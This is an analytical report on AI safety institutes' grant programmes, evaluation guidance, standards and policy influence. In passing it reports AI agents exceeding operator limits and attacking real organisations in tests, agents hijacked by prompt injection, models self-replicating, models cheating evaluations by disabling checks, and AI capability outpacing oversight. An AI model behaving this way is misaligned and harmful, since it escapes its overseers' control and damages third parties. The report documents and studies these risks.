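The largest programme funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. The research covers ways to build systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and ways to stop those actions if a system does attempt them. UK AISI leads the programme with a coalition of governments, companies, charities and investors.

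The project was already large for its field when it began with £15m. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of such research, had spent about $12m on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

In February 2026 another £12m brought the total to £27m. The project had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants averaging at most £450,000. UK AISI had planned to decide in November 2025, so the announcement came about three months late.

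The grants fund a wide range of research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and incentives affect an AI system's behaviour, including what happens if its designers make it forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should have more predictable outcomes than existing methods.

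Canada has backed the Alignment Project since it began, through the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics and runs research for the institute. The British announcements do not include a figure for the Canadian contribution. An Australian government institute joined the project in February 2026.

Among the companies in the coalition, OpenAI gave $7.5m (about £5.6m), roughly a fifth of the £27m. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5m of computing time, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the £27m includes all of that computing time, the two companies supply nearly 40% of the total. Anthropic and Microsoft also support the project, but the announcements do not give the value of their contributions. Private investors can buy stakes in companies that want to sell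 alignment tools.

The grants have produced few visible results so far. The systemic safety projects were supposed to produce findings by April 2026, but by late October 2026 none of the titles and summaries on UK AISI's blog presented results from them or from the Alignment Project. Individual researchers may have published papers elsewhere. UK AISI did share results on its blog from a much smaller commission in 2024, when it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how far AI could automate their own field.

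The delay is more surprising for the systemic safety grants than for the Alignment Project, which recommends that projects last six months to two years. The Alignment Project pays researchers monthly if they report progress and requires a final report from each. Publishing those reports would let outsiders see which projects achieved what they promised.

### Can companies steer the research?

OpenAI sells the kind of system that the Alignment Project studies, and UK AISI tests OpenAI's models. A company in that position might favour research that makes its products easier to control and neglect research that suggests it should build them more slowly. Applicants might also avoid offending a funder they hope will fund their work again.

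The published rules offer some protection. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires a project to be relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and its team to be able to deliver it. UK AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a researcher who helps improve the proposal but cannot sit on the final panel. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that assessors consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and that a selection board makes the funding decisions.

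However, the same guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. It does not specify how much those scores count, or whether a funder can refuse to pay for a project that the panel liked. Any limits on publication depend on the funder and the project. Researchers own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free licence, which it can extend to others.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money did not influence the selection and only let the project fund more proposals that had already passed review. The timing supports this, since full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI's grant became public. The grant therefore probably did not affect what most people proposed. The timing is less reassuring for any later round, because applicants will know who is paying.

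Company influence can also be less direct. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants look for ideas in the research agendas of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists a Google DeepMind scientist on the project's advisory board. Company scientists know the field well, and the board would be weaker without them. But the project's main aim is to find technical ways to make advanced AI safe, so someone who thinks companies should not build it yet would struggle to write a proposal that fits.

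The clearest apparent conflict of interest involves a researcher rather than a company. Bengio sits on the advisory board, and his non-profit, LawZero, won a grant. Under the published rules, the advisory board has no vote on awards, and LawZero's work fits the programme well. Even so, UK AISI could easily remove the doubt by naming who decided on the award and who stood aside.

### Should an institute fund research at all?

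Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should avoid becoming a research funder. They argue that its technical staff are its most valuable asset and that it should use them for work that others can't do. Other public bodies already give out research money, but very few can test an unreleased model for hacking ability.

The Alignment Project shows how much staff time grants can take. UK AISI allowed about a week to review the first applications. Reading 800 applications at half an hour each would take 400 hours. UK AISI researchers then spent several weeks helping to improve the 101 shortlisted proposals and were expected to keep in touch with the winners, typically through monthly calls.

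In return, UK AISI got research in economics, mathematics and cognitive science that it could hardly have done itself, and its partners paid for part of it. Its staff also know which questions about advanced models remain open, which a general research council might not. For the systemic safety grants, established funders organised the reviews and UK AISI only had to choose among proposals that experts had assessed, which seems a reasonable compromise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a similar arrangement for new research on verifying AI systems. UK AISI would help set priorities and lend its technical teams, in partnership with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of ambitious research.

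UK AISI may already be doing less of this work. In February 2026 the government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By mid-August, UK AISI's website for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The website gave no reason, so the change could be due to a shortage of money or staff as easily as a decision to leave research funding to others.

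## Writing guidance and standards

Two organisations can run the same test in Inspect and get different scores because one gave the model clearer instructions or more attempts. Guidance and standards are meant to reduce such differences by describing a method that many organisations can follow. Unlike a model test by UK AISI or US CAISI, a guideline produces no findings about a particular model, but it can affect the work of testers who never deal with the institute that wrote it.

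### Guidance, consensus papers and formal standards

An institute can produce its own guidance fairly quickly. Staff write a draft, usually invite public comments, and publish a final version. A consensus paper requires several institutes to agree on a text. Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards bodies send experts to a committee to write a draft and then vote on it.

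| Document | Who drafts it | How long one example took | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institute's own guidance | Institute staff, usually with outside comments | About five months from a US workshop on AI incidents to ten recommended practices | Voluntary |
| Consensus paper | Members of the International Network | About seven months from a meeting in San Diego to a guide on automated tests | Voluntary, even for members |
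| Formal standard | Experts from national standards bodies | Five years for an ISO specification on testing AI systems | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

Voluntary documents can later affect what organisations have to do. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) suggests that organisations comment early on US CAISI's work, before the resulting standards influence what government buyers require and what supervisors do.

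### American guidance on AI agents

US CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST says the initiative is meant to make agents secure when they act for a user, let them work with other systems, and give people the confidence to adopt them.

The centre had started collecting evidence the month before. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* describes its formal request for information to developers, organisations that use agents, and security researchers. The centre asked what threats agents face, how to measure their security, and whether monitoring or restricting an agent's surroundings reduces the risk. One danger it named was hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent through prompt injection. US CAISI had already run hijacking experiments and concluded that evaluators must keep improving their shared tests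 and try to anticipate unknown weaknesses.

Comments closed on 9 March. People who wanted to take part in online listening sessions had until 20 March to send submissions. The sessions were about what keeps organisations in finance and other fields from adopting AI, not just agents. It is unclear what the sessions produced.

NIST also published a concept paper on agent identity. If an agent orders goods or moves money, the other party needs to know which agent it is dealing with, who authorised it and what it is allowed to do. Two industry coalitions told NIST that this requires durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did. Kotz writes on their behalf that trust in purchases by agents will otherwise erode, especially when a lot of money is involved. Comments on the paper closed on 2 April, and nearly seven months later NIST published Booth's *Design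 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a blog series on the subject.

The main documents from US CAISI and its parent body since the start of 2026 are:

| Date (2026) | Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Request for information | Security of AI agents | Comments closed |
| Early in the year | AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Released as a draft |
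| Early in the year | Concept paper | Identity of AI agents | Comments closed |
| By June | AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published |
| By June | AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published; findings from workshops and existing research |
| October | Ten incident practices | Agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing | Published |
| October | Blog post | Identity of AI agents | Second in a series |
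| November | IR 8621 | Workshop on AI incidents | Published, with plans for further guidance |
| November | SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI helps people do a task | Draft, open for comments until 22 February 2027 |

None of these is a formal standard, and there is no sign so far of a full guideline on securing agents. The October practices, which US CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, come closest. They are for cases in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines the limits its operator has set. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under these practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut the agent down, confirm it is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government.

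A lack of such monitoring let UK AISI's July 2026 incident go on for days. Work on the practices had begun earlier, with a NIST workshop on 14 May that drew more than 400 people. Participants explained why ordinary incident response works poorly for agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same model can behave differently under similar conditions.

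NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to computer security incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover security incidents that involve AI. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, since an AI system can cause harm even if nobody has broken into it.

The newest document in the table, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced on 24 November, uses "SI" for "super intelligence". Under a presidential order, federal agencies must use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", and US CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Uplift" is how much an AI system improves what people can do, compared with, say, an internet search. Measuring it requires a study with people,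 but the result is closer to what governments want to know than a model's test score is.

The office has continued to publish guidance, so Euronews' report in November that it was publishing no reports can apply only to its evaluations of models. Perhaps guidance has continued because it is less sensitive, since it names no company and does not reveal to a foreign government what an American model can do.

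### From joint tests to shared advice

Members of the International Network tried out tests together before the Network issued advice on them. In a July 2025 exercise, they worked on methods for testing agents in three areas: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots. A chatbot's score depends mostly on the model and the question, but an agent's also depends on its tools, the software that controls it and its sandbox settings.

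In December 2025 US CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, with people from industry and technical organisations, to discuss automated tests. The results appeared the following February in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed on eight points:

- Decide what a test is for before building or running it.
- Describe methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
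- Match the test conditions to its purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its normal performance.
- Check the quality of results even when resources are limited, for instance by reading transcripts.
- Report each test separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- Give estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work less well in some of them.

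Most of this is ordinary good scientific practice, which is probably why ten members with different policies could agree on it. They left harder questions open. By July, three institutes had published their own answers to some of them, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

| Question left open in February | Answer published by July |
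|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the model could cause harm? | None announced |
| What should testers do first if money and time are short? | France: identify the decision the test will inform, then start with light tests |
| What should testers disclose? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that would help attackers or spoil the test |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None announced |
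| How should testers evaluate a whole AI system, such as an app built on a model? | Singapore: use realistic conditions, and examine how the system reached a result as well as the result itself |

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that people mostly encounter AI through applications, so testing only the model misses much of the risk. The Japanese and Singaporean trials with companies support this.

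It is hard to tell how much the joint tests contributed to the agreement. The February statement credits the San Diego discussions and members' "ongoing work" but does not mention the July 2025 exercise. The exercise did give members experience of running similar tests in different countries. It covered agents, which members have since found the hardest subject to settle. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their first detailed guide, which leaves out agents, but they plan to cover them next.

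National interests also matter in this work. NIST noted that the February consensus reflected much of US CAISI's own work, and promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The July guide builds mainly on AI 800-2, the American draft, so a national institute can shape international advice by drafting guidance first.

### What the Network's guide recommends

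The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside testers who run existing automated tests on language models. Testers should first define precisely which ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and explain why the chosen benchmark measures it. They should also read some of the questions and check whether the benchmark is so easy that all the leading models get nearly full marks. Another danger is that a model has seen the questions in training.

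To compare models fairly, a tester should always mark their answers by the same criteria, but the instructions given to each model can differ. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, a prompt that works poorly for one of them will lead the tester to underestimate its ability. Adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities is called elicitation.

Elicitation can overstate a model's ability when testers report the score from their best prompt. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will average about 59% by chance. On new questions, the winning prompt would average 50%.

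The guide's remedy is to divide the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which the tester does not look at during tuning

With 200 questions, a tester might explore with 4, tune with 150 and keep 46 for the final score. This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7.4 points with 46 questions and 3.5 with all 200. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions could use a much smaller share for tuning.

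Testers should also record settings that readers might not think of, such as which company runs the model, how much reasoning the model may do and whether its safeguards are on. The company matters because some providers use a compressed version of the model or allow shorter inputs, which can make it perform worse. Before the full run, testers should do a small one and compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that something is wrong with the test or with that copy of the model.

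If a second model marks the answers, people should check a representative sample of its marks. The tester should also keep full records of the questions, answers and marks, and look through them for cheating, such as looking up answers online or disabling a check that the model is failing. The guide says that nobody can reliably detect whether a model has recognised a test if the model does not mention it.

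The guide is practical, and a new testing company could avoid many mistakes by following it. Its main weakness is its narrow scope, which excludes agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It therefore does not cover simulated attacks such as The Last Ones, or much of the other testing that governments set up these institutes to do. It also gives no advice on interpreting results, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are acceptable.

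*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the guidance as help for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. No one checks whether testers follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI creates a stronger incentive to do so, because it calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, and the guidance could help testers meet that requirement.

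### The ISO standards on testing AI

The slowest route is through a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing, with Part 8 devoted to generative AI. The history of Part 2, a general overview, suggests how long Part 8 could take.

Jeon Jong-hong first proposed Part 2. He is a researcher at ETRI, the public laboratory that hosts South Korea's safety institute, and he edited the text with Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting, a company that grew out of ETRI. Two subcommittees, one for AI and one for software testing, formed a joint working group and spent five years on the text. ISO published it on 3 November 2025.

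Part 2 adapts existing standards for software testing to AI. It adds tests of the training data and of the trained model, and describes ways to look for bias, deliberate attacks and "drift", a decline in performance as the world changes. Testers are supposed to put the most effort into the most serious risks. Part 2 is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing or lack enough agreement for a full international standard.

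Part 8 is also planned as a technical specification. It will contain definitions, requirements and advice for judging the quality and safety of systems that answer text prompts with text, such as chatbots, including the use of benchmarks. In March 2026 ETRI still described it as a future standard. It is unclear what stage it has reached since or who proposed it, although ETRI intends to lead further work on the series. Work on Part 7, which covers attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, began in March 2025 with Jeon as editor and has a target date of December 2027.

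There is no evidence that the Korean safety institute helped to write any of these, although it shares a host with the standards team. It could not have started Part 2, because that work began about four years before the institute opened. ETRI credits its standards researchers and funding from two projects on AI medical devices. The institute may have advised informally on the later parts.

ETRI also claims that Part 2 supplies the kind of testing standard that the Korean AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act require for high-risk systems, but this is overstated for the EU. Under the EU Act, following a standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance only if it is a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised. An ISO text can become the basis for one with further work. In Japan, J-AISI's conformity assessment group could eventually use standards like these.

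### Britain's paper for developers and its plan with Canada

UK AISI's paper of 12 October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, is for the companies that build the most advanced models, whereas the Network's guide is for outside testers. The paper describes new challenges for these companies, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how UK AISI intends to develop those practices with industry and others. This makes it closer to a programme of work than a finished guideline.

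The institute has a good basis for such advice because it has seen how several competing companies protect their models. But it will depend on the same companies to help write the practices and to adopt them. Some of its new £120m is for technical standards, so the institute should at least have money for the work.

A day after the paper was published, Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to work on "interoperable standards", so that each can recognise security practices that meet the other's requirements. A Canadian company might then need only one assessment to sell its product in both countries. The governments will also identify priorities for common international standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations between their institutes.

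The two institutes already cooperate closely, so the plan is realistic, but it is still only a plan. The announcement names no standard, sets no deadline and provides no money. Recognition would also require each country to trust the other's assessors, which is often harder than agreeing on a text.

### Is it too early for standards?

The case for waiting to set standards is that nobody yet knows how to measure AI safety well. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, calls the science relatively immature. Developers have an interest in delaying strict standards, but the Forum does offer early advice on testing, and its claim about the science is hard to dispute. UK AISI's hacking tests have needed harder tasks and much higher token limits within a few years. A standard that fixed the token limit in 2024 would now make models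 look less dangerous than they are.

Work on Part 2 of the ISO series, for example, started around 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and by the time it came out the committee needed a separate part for generative AI. Standards can also encourage people to measure the wrong things. The Network's guide warns that automated marking favours abilities a machine can easily score, and a standard could spread that bias to every tester who follows it.

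Delaying standards also causes problems. If one institute allows a model 10m tokens and another allows 100m, a difference between their scores reveals little about the models. A buyer cannot compare two products that different companies have tested in different ways, and a regulator cannot easily enforce a duty to test without agreement on what a proper test is. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports a growing consensus that current evaluations fall short and that governments and researchers need to fix this promptly. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a July meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments, argues that AI safety needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards. FAR.AI is a testing organisation and would benefit from such standards.

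Both sides have a point, but about different parts of a test. Rules on reporting can come early, because a record of the model version, token limit, prompts and marking criteria will be useful whatever the best method turns out to be. It would also let a later researcher work out why two old results disagree. Fixing particular benchmarks or pass marks is riskier, because they can be out of date within a year. The Network has mostly kept to rules on reporting. As a result, two testers can both follow its guide, choose different benchmarks and prompts, and produce scores that nobody can compare directly.

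Institutes can also write rules for running tests safely before measurement improves. A shared rule requiring someone to watch an agent with internet access would have been easy to write before July 2026, and it could have shortened UK AISI's incident by days.

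## What is known about output and influence

The guide to automated tests that the International Network's members published is an output. If a testing company sets aside questions for a final score because the guide recommends it, that is uptake. If the improved test then catches a dangerous model that would otherwise have reached the public, that is an outcome. Official claims often fail to separate these. In DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), the government writes that UK AISI's research informs British policymaking, "to help keep British businesses, critical infrastructure and the public safe". Anyone can check whether policy documents use the research, but it is much harder to establish that the research makes anyone safer.

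| Level | Question | Good evidence | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | What did the institute produce? | Published findings, software and guidance, or a dated list of confidential reports | Budgets and staff numbers |
| Uptake | Did anyone outside the institute use it? | A record by the user, such as a developer's account of a repair or a minister's letter | The institute's own statement that it is influential |
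| Outcome | Did harm or risk change as a result? | A comparison with what would have happened without the institute | A year without a disaster |

### A year of posts

UK AISI's blog is the easiest record of its output to count. It carried at least 49 posts in the year to 30 November 2026, including 48 by mid-November and a letter to the prime minister on 30 November. The count excludes any other posts from the second half of November.

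Each post counts once, under the main subject of its title and summary. Posts that report tests of a model or explain how to run them count as model testing, even if the tests concern a crime such as fraud. A partnership counts under a kind of work only if it is mainly about that work.

| Kind of work | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 23 | Hacking tests of GPT-5.5; a study of how chatbots persuade people |
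| Safeguards | 4 | Automated jailbreaks; attacks on companies' internal monitors |
| Harm mitigation | 3 | Abuse imagery; AI voices; AI for cyber-defence |
| Sector trials | 0 | None |
| Software and grants | 5 | Transect; grants to 60 alignment projects |
| Standards | 3 | Best practice for developers |
| None of the six | 11 | Agreements with Australia and Germany; a study of how people use AI agents |

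Some posts could have been classified differently. If RealityTest and the fraud framework were counted by their subject, harm mitigation would have five posts and model testing 21, so model testing would still have by far the most.

The number of posts on a topic does not show how much work went into it. UK AISI has tested models for chemical and biological dangers since at least May 2024, yet only two of the 49 posts are mainly about biology and none is mainly about chemistry. About half of the model-testing posts concern hacking. Secrecy probably explains the difference, because a score on a simulated network reveals less than details of a test involving pathogens. A week of attacks on a company's filters may also produce only a private report, while a few sentences about a new partnership count as one post, the same as a study that took months.

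The count also doesn't reflect differences in reliability between posts. The persuasion study appeared in the journal *Science*, so reviewers outside government had examined it. Judging by their summaries, most of the others had no outside review before publication.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, by contrast, lists nine pieces of work on evaluation methods and guides for 2025, none of which is a test result for a named model. The nine include its evaluation software, a guide to attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and a handbook on responding to AI incidents. Its staff also chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese AI standards, and each committee met six times. Under the British counting rule, nearly all of this work would count as software or standards.

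### Two reports for a wider audience

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends across tests since November 2023. It covers hacking, chemistry and biology, models' ability to act independently, and political persuasion. On average, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute concluded that some of the barriers that had limited risky research to trained specialists were eroding. It was also concerned that models were getting better at copying themselves to other computers (self-replication).

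In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, called the institute's report the most robust public evidence on AI progress from any government body. She may well be right, since few governments publish anything comparable, but she was describing her own institute's work.

Transformer points out that one of UK AISI's main findings, a doubling time of eight months for hacking tasks, is similar to what METR had found for software tasks. The agreement makes the estimate more believable, but it also means that a government without an institute could have learned roughly the same thing from METR.

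Parts of the report were out of date within months. By February 2026 the institute had sharply cut its estimate of the doubling time. The report had also found early signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments, and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. Seven months later, agents in one of those tests attacked real people and organisations.

UK AISI coordinated the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, then called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The report reviews research on AI's progress and risks and sets out where experts disagree. Coordinating it was useful, but the report draws on research from many countries, so a government that cites it is not necessarily using UK AISI's own findings.

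### What developers changed

The clearest evidence that a developer has acted on an institute's findings is the developer's own description of a specific fix. An obvious place for this is the system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. A useful entry would identify the weakness the institute found, the change the company made and the result of a new test. A card that mentions only that an institute tested the model is evidence only that the institute had access.

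OpenAI's 2025 account of the fixes it made after British and American tests comes close to this standard. It connects findings to changes, but it is the company's own account and lacks full before-and-after figures.

For the big releases of 2026, it is easier to show that UK AISI tested a model than that the developer changed it as a result. Anthropic had its own reasons to restrict Mythos Preview, and its new classifier for Fable 5 followed a discovery at Amazon. UK AISI had access to Astra before release but published its finding about unauthorised attacks more than three weeks after OpenAI began the rollout, though OpenAI may have had the results earlier.

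The testing incident of July 2026 led to recorded changes at Anthropic, which tightened its monitoring. It's an awkward example of influence, though, because the incident was partly an accident in the institute's own test.

### Findings that reached ministers

In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated 15 April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. According to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, the ministers relied on UK AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. This is good evidence that the government used the institute's work, because the ministers named the institute and used a specific result in the month it came out. It is not known whether any company improved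 its defences after reading the letter.

A more prominent case is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter that UK AISI's two directors wrote on 29 November 2026. Burnham, who had taken office in July, asked the institute to publish the letter, and it did so the next day.

The directors' main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a more capable one without people involved. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Their central conclusion is that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remain "highly uncertain". They also see no reliable evidence that today's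 safety techniques, which already have significant limitations, will be good enough for much more capable systems.

The business magazine Inc. Russia gives a fuller account of the argument. The directors drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers:

- At Anthropic, the company's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the research involved substantial help from AI, but no part of developing a new model was fully autonomous.
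- At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents doing the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day. At the start of the year the figure was about half a day.
- In September the agents' work at OpenAI, valued at the prices outside customers pay, cost about twice as much as the researchers' salaries, not counting shares.

The danger can arise even while people are still involved. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake that those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Outsiders might not find out in time, because companies use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. De Zoete and Burnikell thought development could speed up considerably as early as 2027.

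They also gave reasons why it might not. Computing power and new training data could run short, and AI systems still have trouble interpreting ambiguous results by themselves. Many of the figures are the developers' own estimates, and Anthropic had already published the 26% figure in September. The institute mainly added a judgement about what such figures mean, from people who had seen the companies' models but did not work for the companies.

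Burnham immediately used the letter, reading its main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November and keeping the phrase about uncertainty. According to Inc. Russia, the institute was drafting voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts the G20 in 2027.

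It is less certain that the letter changed Burnham's mind. Hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham told MPs that the hackers had used AI tools. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the writer Tom Ough, who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. That seems about right, because the attack made AI politically urgent and the letter gave the prime minister an expert argument for treating the problem as larger than cyber-attacks.

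Other influence may leave no record. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer. Someone in both jobs can pass on a finding in conversation, and outsiders currently can't confirm or rule out such advice.

In Japan, the interior and communications ministry's AI security subcommittee used J-AISI's survey of known attacks on AI systems as reference material at its first meeting. J-AISI reports this itself, but the claim is specific enough to check. J-AISI may have more lasting influence through the AI Guidelines for Business, issued by the economy and communications ministries, because it shares the secretariat for the study group that keeps them up to date. A third version of the guidelines came out in March 2026.

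The American evidence is weaker, since US CAISI's test results reportedly had little effect on the export controls of June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill that month to establish the office in law. The vote is evidence that some members of Congress want the office to survive, but it does not show that anyone acted on its tests.

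### What MPs found

Parliament has examined UK AISI mostly as part of a wider argument about regulation. On 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a committee chair asked the government in a letter published by Parliament whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee call the institute's work "invaluable" and internationally recognised, but point out that the institute is not a regulator. They argue that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

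That last gap matters most for influence. A company may repair a flaw if it agrees with UK AISI, but it can also disagree and release the model anyway, and the public may never hear about the disagreement. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee heard that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

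The committee wants a new law and a regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

In their inquiry, MPs took evidence from witnesses but did not audit the institute's work, so their praise for it is a considered opinion. An auditor with access to the confidential reports could learn more by checking, for a sample of weaknesses, when the institute reported each one, whether the company fixed it, and whether the fix survived a new attack.

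### Has the work reduced harm?

Probably no published study compares the amount of harm or risk with and without an institute's work. Such a study would be hard to do because UK AISI is three years old, most of its findings are confidential, and no similar country lacked access to the same AI products over that period.

Trends in harm alone do not show whether a safety institute is effective. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, but attacks might have been more numerous or more damaging without UK AISI. Attackers also had better models by then, and investigators may have become better at recognising when attackers had used AI.

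A quiet period would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic misuse of AI is 2% a year without an institute and that the institute's work halves it to 1%. The chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe would be:

- without the institute: 0.98³, or about 94%
- with the institute: 0.99³, or about 97%

If an institute halved a small risk of catastrophe, that would be a great success, but three years without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely with or without its work.

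ITPro reported in October that two pilot schemes had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, but it did not specify what UK AISI contributed. Each repair makes some attack harder, but the number of repairs is an intermediate result and does not measure how many attackers would have found the same flaws.

Secrecy hides much of the institutes' effect. UK AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. These agreements could conceal successes as well as failures. If the institute persuaded a company to delay a dangerous model, for example, both might prefer to keep it private.

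Developers' own tests create another difficulty, because a company might have found the same flaw without help. The institute's contribution is then only the flaws that the company missed. Suppose UK AISI finds 12 flaws in a filter, the company's staff find 30, and 8 flaws are on both lists. The institute has contributed 4 new ones. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, by a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

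N = a × b / m

Here a and b are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number both found. The company found 30 flaws, including 8 of the institute's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 45 in total. The two teams together have found 34 different flaws, so about 11 remain to be found.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both teams would find the obvious jailbreaks first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Even so, a company and an institute could publish these three numbers for each test without helping an attacker. Readers could judge the institute's value far better from them than from a total of vulnerabilities found.

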